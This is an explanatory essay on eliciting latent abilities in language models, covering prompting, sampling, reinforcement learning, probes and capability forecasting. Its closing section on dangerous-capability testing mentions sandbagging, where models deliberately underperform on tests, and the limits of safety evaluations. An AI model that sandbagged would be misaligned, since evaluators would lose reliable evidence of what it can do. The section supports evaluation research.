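Some sceptics doubt that a language model trained only on earlier physics could discover general relativity. They argue that prediction rewards finding patterns in plentiful data, while Einstein had very few observations that conflicted with Newton and had to guess new principles first. Pretraining alone would do little to push a model towards a new theory of gravity, because the drift of Mercury's orbit would hardly affect its loss. But a model can also reason about a problem after training, and the sceptics' argument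 doesn't rule out that it could find the theory that way.

Smaller discoveries may be more useful tests for now. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether vintage models can come up with inventions from just after their cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, or the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. These probably differ widely in difficulty. Engineers had been trying to build helicopters for decades by 1930, so a model could get much of the way to Sikorsky's design by improving on earlier attempts, while Turing's paper depended on a new definition of what it means to compute something.

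## How is an ability that a model does not normally show brought out?

Talkie's base model could describe few of the historical events in its training text until post-training taught it to answer questions. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out an ability that a model already has. Their methods range from rewording a prompt to long runs of reinforcement learning. A method that involves less training can teach the model less, so its success is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

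### Prompting with examples or reasoning steps

Prompting with examples is meant to show a model which task the user wants, on the assumption that the model can already do it. In 2022, Min and others tested this by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Many of the labels were now wrong, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing what the questions and answers looked like.

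Prompting with reasoning steps relies on a model being able to carry out each step of a solution, even if it can't produce the answer at once. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long problem may need more computation than the model can do before it starts its answer. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps. Also in 2022, Wei and others gave PaLM eight example school mathematics problems, followed by a new one. PaLM solved about 18% of the new problems when the examples included only the answers, and about 57% when they also included the working. The method didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

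### Sampling many answers

A model that usually fails may still succeed occasionally. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.001$, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% for one attempt, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Repeated sampling can therefore work even when the model rarely succeeds, as long as someone can identify the right answer, for example with a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. Without a checker, people often take the most common answer, which misses a right answer that appears only once in 1,000 attempts.

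A benchmark's pass@k is an average over problems, so it can rank models differently than accuracy on one attempt does. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first scores 50% on a single attempt and the second 10%. With 64 attempts, the first still scores 50% and the second 99.9%.

Lucky guesses also count as successes. Answers to the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, so it would "solve" about 63% of the problems at pass@1,000. Researchers have to read the model's reasoning to rule out lucky guesses.

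### How a chess model can outplay its teachers

Developers can also change how a model chooses each token. Temperature sampling raises every token's probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near 0 makes the model choose its most probable token almost every time.

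Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used low-temperature sampling to get chess models to play better than anyone they had learned from. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict Lichess games, leaving out players above a set rating limit. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its limit.

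Lowering the temperature helps because individual errors average out. Suppose that, in some position, weak players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, and the best move's share rises to 73%. Near 0, the model always plays the most common move, which here is the best one. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat that mistake more often.

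Stockfish evaluated the moves of the model limited to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. At the lower temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' errors are less varied, so a vote removes fewer of them. They found less variety in that group's moves, but could measure it only in positions that occur in many games. They also describe their results as evidence that errors cancel out, not that a model can find ideas its teachers lacked. The method works only if the good move is already the most probable one. Karvonen's skill vector, by contrast, brought out better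 chess moves by changing the model's activations.

### Sampling whole answers

A low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, which can favour a start that is probable only because several less likely answers share it. Suppose a model can give only three answers, "ab" with probability 0.4, "ba" with 0.3 and "bb" with 0.3. The most probable answer is "ab", but the most probable first token is "b". At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of starting with "a", and so of answering "ab", falls from 0.4 to 0.31. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead, then rescaling them to sum to 1, raises the probability of "ab" to 0.47.

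Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the second method power sampling. There are far too many possible answers to list, so they approximate the method. The model writes part of an answer, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. The algorithm keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours text to which the model gives a high probability. These steps repeat as the answer grows. The procedure uses no training and no information about whether the answer is right.

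Karan and Du compared this with training the models on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Accuracy on one attempt (%) | No change | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
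| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Much of what reinforcement learning added to the Qwen model was evidently available without that training. On MATH500, sampling at a low temperature alone produced two-thirds of that gain. Phi-3.5-mini is weaker evidence, because it was already instruction-tuned and its reinforcement learning had plainly gone badly, leaving it worse at programming.

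Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version with comparable accuracy that runs 7 to 40 times faster. Both versions depend on the model giving correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, which is less likely for problems far beyond the model's usual level.

### Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations

Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations relies on the model already having the knowledge and skills it needs but not using them in the desired form. In 2023, Zhou and others fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and responses. Human judges rated its answers to new requests as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. A thousand examples can't contain the facts needed to answer questions on many different subjects, so most of those facts must have come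 from pretraining.

This argument gets weaker as the number of demonstrations grows. It also doesn't apply if the demonstrations come from a much stronger model and show ways of reasoning that the student has never used.

### Elicitation without any correct answers

Demonstrations require someone who knows the right answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without them. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a base model label a set of examples and looks for labels that fit together well. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

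$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-I(D)$$

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Without $I(D)$, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

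The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

A Llama model fine-tuned on ICM's labels was 77.0% accurate at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for one fine-tuned on correct labels. At judging whether answers to trick questions were true, the scores were 90.9% and 92.0%. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, and fine-tuning on human annotators' labels gave 65.5%. On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was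 about 80% accurate, while people were 60% accurate.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on ICM's labels of which responses were better, then used its scores to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. Another Anthropic reward model scored the responses, so the result depends partly on which kinds of response that model rates highly.

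*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a reason why coherent labels tend to be accurate. A pretrained model gives a higher joint probability to labels that follow a rule that is simple for the model, and a simple rule is more likely to hold for new examples. But the simplest rule may not be the one the user has in mind. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the unlabelled poems indicated this preference.

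Real tasks can have the same problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods, including several kinds of probe and a simpler procedure in which a model repeatedly relabels its own examples. With one exception, when the methods were used to label politicians' statements as true or false, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Most methods also lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. When the data mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods labelled both with about equal confidence.

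These methods therefore assume that the wanted concept is more prominent in the model than any other concept that divides the examples. If this assumption is wrong, the error would be hardest to notice where people can't check the answers, which is also where they would most want to use these methods.

### Reinforcement learning and the exploration problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the scores of those attempts. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem.

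This makes rare successes hard to learn from. If a model has a success rate of 1 in 100,000 and makes 64 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{64}\approx 0.00064$$

or about once in 1,600 groups. Reinforcement learning then has almost nothing to reinforce. With a success rate of 1 in 100, nearly half of the groups would contain a success. So the method assumes that the model can already solve some of the training problems at a reasonable rate.

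Training on easier problems can help when a model almost never completes a task. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on the separate steps raises each rate to 50%, the model completes the task about 3% of the time, and 87% of groups of 64 attempts contain at least one success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities this way, by improving parts the model can already sometimes do until it can combine them.

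### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of those problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

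Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the models choose good solutions more often but taught them no new ones, and that it narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They checked that the base models' successes weren't just guesses. Of 25 school mathematics problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this was tested on only two problems. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

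Whether reinforcement learning has added an ability depends on whether the base model would already produce the solution in a realistic number of attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes some people's view that reinforcement learning can never add an ability, because it only reweights outputs that the base model could already produce. That argument would also imply that the base model can already prove every theorem, since a language model gives every possible text, including each proof, a probability above zero.

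Researchers at NVIDIA replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Their 2025 method, ProRL, used much longer training on more varied problems, and the trained model solved some problems that the original model failed even with many attempts. But the original model had already been fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a base model. NVIDIA later reported that even prolonged training reached a plateau, and in its next method the model made many more attempts at each problem.

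### The evidence from 2026

Newer experiments support parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Early in training, most of the improvement came from putting answers in the required format. In one run, however, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy measured without regard to format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

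*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with its RL-trained version one token at a time to locate the gain from RL. The base model attempted 120 AIME problems, and the two models' most likely next tokens differed at only about 4% of positions.

| How the answer was written | Correct on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
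| As above, always using the base model's top choice where the two disagree | 14.7 |
| Base model, using the trained model's top choice where the two disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

The trained model always began with "Alright", and starting the base model's answer with that word alone produced 35% of the improvement. Taking all the disputed tokens from the trained model produced 90.5%. So the base model could carry out most of the reasoning if something else made a few key choices. But knowing which choices to make may itself be an ability. A weak chess player who could ask a grandmaster about one move in 25 would also win more games, but that wouldn't show that the player already had the grandmaster's skill.

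The same experiments limit what can be concluded from Karan and Du's result. Power sampling improved three base models by 2 to 4 percentage points on MATH500, but their trained versions still scored 8 to 12 points higher. On the AIME problems it gave no consistent improvement, and more answers ended in repetition or broke off before a final answer. Making a model's likely outputs even more likely seems to help on moderately difficult problems but not on hard ones.

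The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add something comes from an artificial setting in which researchers controlled all the pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing long strings to the right letter within 256 tokens, too few to write out every step of the harder problems.

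Given 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved even hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts improved it faster at first, but progress then stalled. Fine-tuning trained the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones, whereas reinforcement learning also made steps common in failed attempts less likely. A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits gave the same overall result.

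The pretrained model already knew the individual rules, but the token limit made the problems very hard for it. Reinforcement learning taught it to do several steps at once. This procedure is new in a useful sense, since the model almost never produced complete solutions of this kind before, but it combines only rules the model already knew.

*Select and Improve* (2026) shows that what reinforcement learning brings out depends on the methods a model already knows. Its models first learned from demonstrations to solve arithmetic puzzles by reasoning forwards, backwards or either way. Reinforcement learning then taught the model that knew both methods to choose the right one for each type of puzzle. Models that knew only one method learned to apply it to longer puzzles, but their accuracy levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and they didn't discover the other method.

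These results suggest that when a model already succeeds occasionally, reinforcement learning mostly makes it use the successful approaches more often. If training lasts long enough and includes problems that range from easy to hard, the model can also learn to combine existing skills into procedures it would almost never have produced before. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning supplying the basic skills themselves.

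### What the open problems solved in 2026 show

AI systems have recently solved problems whose answers could not have been in any training text. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. In September, *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in 88 hours. Credit for the method is disputed, but the proof passed a computer check.

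These results show that such systems can do more than repeat solutions they have read. But the systems had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that next-token prediction alone produced the ability. The scale of the search matters too, because 10,000 agents with a proof checker can find a proof that a single attempt would almost never produce, especially if the agents build on one another's work.

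Pretraining was probably still essential. A network with random weights would almost never write a valid proof, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reinforce. To find out how much more pretraining contributed, researchers would have to give a base model the same agents, proof checker and computing time.

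## Can an ability be detected before the model has shown it?

A model that lacks an ability can give the same wrong answers as a model that has it but needs a different prompt. Training the model until it succeeds may teach it the ability rather than reveal it, but researchers who stop too early may miss an ability that a little more effort would have brought out.

Researchers have tried to detect an ability before a model shows it by measuring how much training the model needs to show it, and by looking for the ability in the model's activations.

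### How much data pretraining replaces

If pretraining has already supplied most of an ability, a pretrained model should need much less data to learn the task than a model that starts from random weights. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, turned this comparison into a measure called effective data transferred. They trained some transformers on Python code from scratch and fine-tuned others on it after pretraining on English text. The measure, $D_T$, is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the loss of a pretrained model of the same size. When Python was scarce, it roughly followed

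$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives $19{,}000\times 9.7\times 774$, or about 142 million characters, so pretraining on English was worth about 475 times that much Python. Hernandez and colleagues measured a ratio nearer 1,000 for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide. With ten times as much Python, the formula's ratio falls to about 72, which means pretraining helps most when there is little other data to learn from.

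When half the pretraining data is code in other programming languages, the formula gives about 545 million characters for the same example, nearly four times the figure for text alone.

The English text may have contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore mixed in that much Python. They expected the effective amount of Python to double if stray Python explained the result, but it rose 4.5 times, and they concluded that most of the benefit came from English. This doesn't quite rule out stray Python, because the same result suggests that each character of Python mixed into pretraining counts as about three and a half characters, so stray Python making up less than 0.1% of the text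 could have been enough to produce the original effect.

The measure also depends on loss, and a lower loss on Python files doesn't mean that a model can write a working program. Python files contain English comments and names, which a model pretrained on English would predict better anyway. Small models with plenty of Python to train on did worse with pretraining than when trained from scratch, perhaps because pretraining had left their weights hard to change.

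*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that the original study considered only transfer from English to Python, and didn't vary the amount of pretraining data. It proposes the formula

$$L=(A\,p^{-a}+G)\,f^{-b}+E$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining data, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $E$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and $A$, $a$ and $b$ are constants. $G$, the "transfer gap", is what remains when $p$ becomes very large. If $G$ is zero, enough pretraining can replace fine-tuning. If it is large, the model still needs examples of the task, however much other text it has read.

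### How few parameters need to change

Another approach limits how much a model can learn from fine-tuning. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and others trained only small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

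*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports an even more extreme case. Training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model within 5% of full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. On six harder mathematics benchmarks, 196 parameters kept 87% of the improvement. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase. That is too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed.

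But the model didn't necessarily get this ability from next-token prediction. The Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned. So had the larger model in a study by Ward, Riechers and Shai, who recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's benchmark performance with a very simple change to the weights. These results separate the last stage of training from everything before it, so we would learn more about pretraining by running the same test on base models.

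### Counting the bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its fine-tuning data. Their quantity, excess description length (EDL), is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$th example just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL adds up, in bits, how much higher each $\ell_i$ was than $L_{\text{test}}$.

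Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and end at 0.1. The first drops to 0.1 after ten questions, so its EDL is $10\times 0.9=9$ bits. The second improves steadily over 500 questions and has an EDL of about 225 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably only had to learn which of its existing skills to use.

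According to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows if training is eliciting an ability, but may rise at first if training is teaching one. *Bits That Count*, a related study that applies the measure to language models, found that reaching a similar score took orders of magnitude less information when training elicited an ability than when it taught one, and that a single example was sometimes enough to elicit it.

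The measure could become circular if researchers simply called whatever takes few bits "elicited". Donoway and colleagues describe a control that helps address this, in which models first learned multiplication in one notation. This made a later multiplication task look like eliciting instead of teaching, and reduced the information thresholds 10 to 100 times, so the measure does respond to what a model already knows. But it also depends on the training method, and the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. Learning the answer format can distort the measure too, because a model that picks up the format quickly looks as if it already had the ability.

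### Image models that could draw more than their prompts showed

All of these measures require some training. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, needed no extra training to detect abilities in image models well before an ordinary prompt could elicit them.

The experiment used small diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise. The models trained on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, with prompts that gave the colour and size as numbers. They were then tested on drawing a small blue circle, which they had never seen.

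At first, the models drew images close to those they had seen in training. If the sizes in the training images differed more visibly than the colours, for example, a model asked for a small blue circle drew a small red one. Park and colleagues plotted accuracy on colour against accuracy on size during training. The curve headed towards the point for a small red circle, then turned sharply towards the point for a small blue one while the model was still drawing the wrong colour.

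The researchers took copies of the model saved throughout training and tried two other ways to get a small blue circle. In one, they added the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt. In the other, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked in all five training runs from about 6,000 steps, which was also when the curve turned. Ordinary prompts worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in the others.

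Neither intervention worked before the turn, so they did not make the circle blue by themselves. The model must have learned something at that point that made them effective. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier copies. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, the combined model could draw small blue circles from about when the interventions began to work. This suggests that the later training mostly taught the model to connect the prompt to an ability it already had.

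The same thing happened with photographs of faces, where the missing combination was a woman wearing a hat. Accuracy with interventions rose at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still didn't produce a woman wearing a hat after 2 million.

This is good evidence that ordinary prompts can miss an ability for a long time, or permanently. But most of it comes from simple artificial images, and Park and colleagues knew which combination to look for and which internal change represented "blue". Their method still requires the model to show the ability, at least under intervention.

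### Have researchers found this in language models?

Part of an ability can be detected before the model has shown it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. For each copy, it compared what a probe could find in the last layer's activations with what the model predicted.

After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". In its last step, it multiplies its final activations $h$ by a learned vector for each token, so it prefers "are" only if

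$$h\cdot(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}})>0$$

Suppose $h$ is (1, 3) after a plural subject and (1, −3) after a singular one. If the difference between the two vectors is (1, 0), its dot product with $h$ is 1 in both cases, so the model always chooses "are". A probe that reads the second number in $h$ will correctly identify whether the subject is singular or plural every time, but the model can't use that number to choose the verb.

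A similar delay occurred in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. By training step 512 of 143,000, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own choice of verb was no better than chance. When He and colleagues made the output vectors learn faster in much smaller models, the gap between probe and output closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. At least part of the delay was therefore at the output, rather than at the input as in Park and colleagues' image models. The tasks were very simple, however, with only two possible answers.

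In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) found similar delays on harder tasks, such as multiplication, in small transformers trained from scratch. Probes could extract the right next token before the models could produce it. But Billa trained the probes on correct answers, so the probes may have supplied a step that the models still lacked.

Language models clearly hold some information before their outputs reflect it, but these studies don't show that steering can bring out an ability before prompting can, as it did in the image models. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models at eight points in training. At every size, a probe could read the relevant information by step 1,000, when the output still contained little of it. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. This had no clear effect on the answers in 43 of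 48 cases and made them worse in four early ones. A more elaborate intervention might have worked, since the best direction for reading a fact need not be the one the model uses.

### Reading answers without asking for them

A probe normally needs labelled examples, which is a problem if nobody knows the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's answers in its activations without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It removes the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, then trains a probe $p$ to minimise

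$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two versions. The first term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second rules out the lazy solution of giving both a probability of 0.5.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe on that model's activations was still 83.8% accurate.

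Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula isn't specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe makes both terms zero if it gives $p(x^+)=1$ and $p(x^-)=0$ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. A probe that tracks letter counts can therefore score as well as one that tracks truth, and training finds whichever feature stands out most in the activations.

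Probes trained without labels can learn to detect almost any feature of a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was favourable fell to chance, and many of them had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. In a second experiment, the prompt gave the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes learned to detect her opinion. This test was a little unfair, because the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, but documents that report somebody's opinion are extremely common.

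Removing the most prominent feature doesn't solve the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. Newer methods such as internal coherence maximization can also identify the wrong concept. A labelled probe is safer when people have reliable answers to at least some similar questions.

### Can abilities be forecast?

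Developers can predict fairly well how the loss will fall as they add data and parameters. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits that loss into a part due to the unavoidable uncertainty of language and an excess, and argues that reducing the excess improves a model's skills. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text. The same small drop could come from better spelling, better arithmetic or a little of each, so developers can't tell from the drop which skill will appear next.

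Scores on a particular task are more specific but can stay near zero for a long time. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. In 2023, Schaeffer and others argued that some sudden jumps in ability result from this kind of scoring, and that the probability of the correct answer improves more gradually.

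That probability can therefore give an early but imprecise warning. In Billa's experiments, it passed the halfway mark when accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. Models had by then completed between a fifteenth and a third of the training they needed to reach 50% accuracy.

Billa also looked for warnings in the number of dimensions that a model's activations effectively use. This number fell early in training, then recovered. For hard tasks, it reached its lowest point before the model learned the task, at every size tested. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the lowest point came about 49,000 steps before the model learned a logical deduction task, though the test had only 26 questions. Easy tasks had no such warning, because the models learned them while the number was still falling. The overall pattern was similar in small and large models, so researchers may be able to use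 a small model to predict when a larger one will reorganise its activations, but they can't use it to predict what the larger model will be able to do with them.

Developers use small or briefly trained models to forecast what larger ones will do, but the outputs of these models can be misleading. He and colleagues point out that such models may have learned more than their outputs show. An ability that no smaller model has shown is even harder to forecast, because there is no trend to extend.

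### What a failed safety test rules out

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities before release. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have repeatedly brought out latent abilities after a model's release, sometimes long after.

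Even many failures may not show that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 1,000 independent attempts with one prompt, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 0.3%, because a model with a 0.3% success rate would fail all 1,000 attempts in only 5% of such tests. But 10,000 attempts could still produce several successes. The limit also applies only to that prompt. PaLM's translations improved a great deal when researchers changed "French:" to "Français:" in the prompt.

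Some models may also deliberately do badly on a test, whether or not their developers intended it, as Tice, Kreer and colleagues describe in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025).

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses two ways to get a more reliable upper limit. Testers can prompt a version of the model that developers have trained to be helpful and not to refuse dangerous requests, or they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Prompting is more convenient because testers can reuse one helpful version for many tests. But in *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared methods on models they knew had the ability being tested, and fine-tuning worked best. The paper supports using fine-tuning wherever testers can.

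Failure after careful fine-tuning is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure after a few prompts, because eliciting an existing ability usually takes little training. It still isn't proof, because fine-tuning failed to bring out a good deal of what the orbit models encoded about forces. A poor dataset or training method could hide a dangerous ability in the same way.

If a model shows an ability after fine-tuning, testers may not know whether the fine-tuning elicited the ability or taught it. For safety, that matters less than how much data and computing the fine-tuning took. If a few hundred examples and an afternoon of computing are enough, anyone who can fine-tune the model could get the same ability from it.
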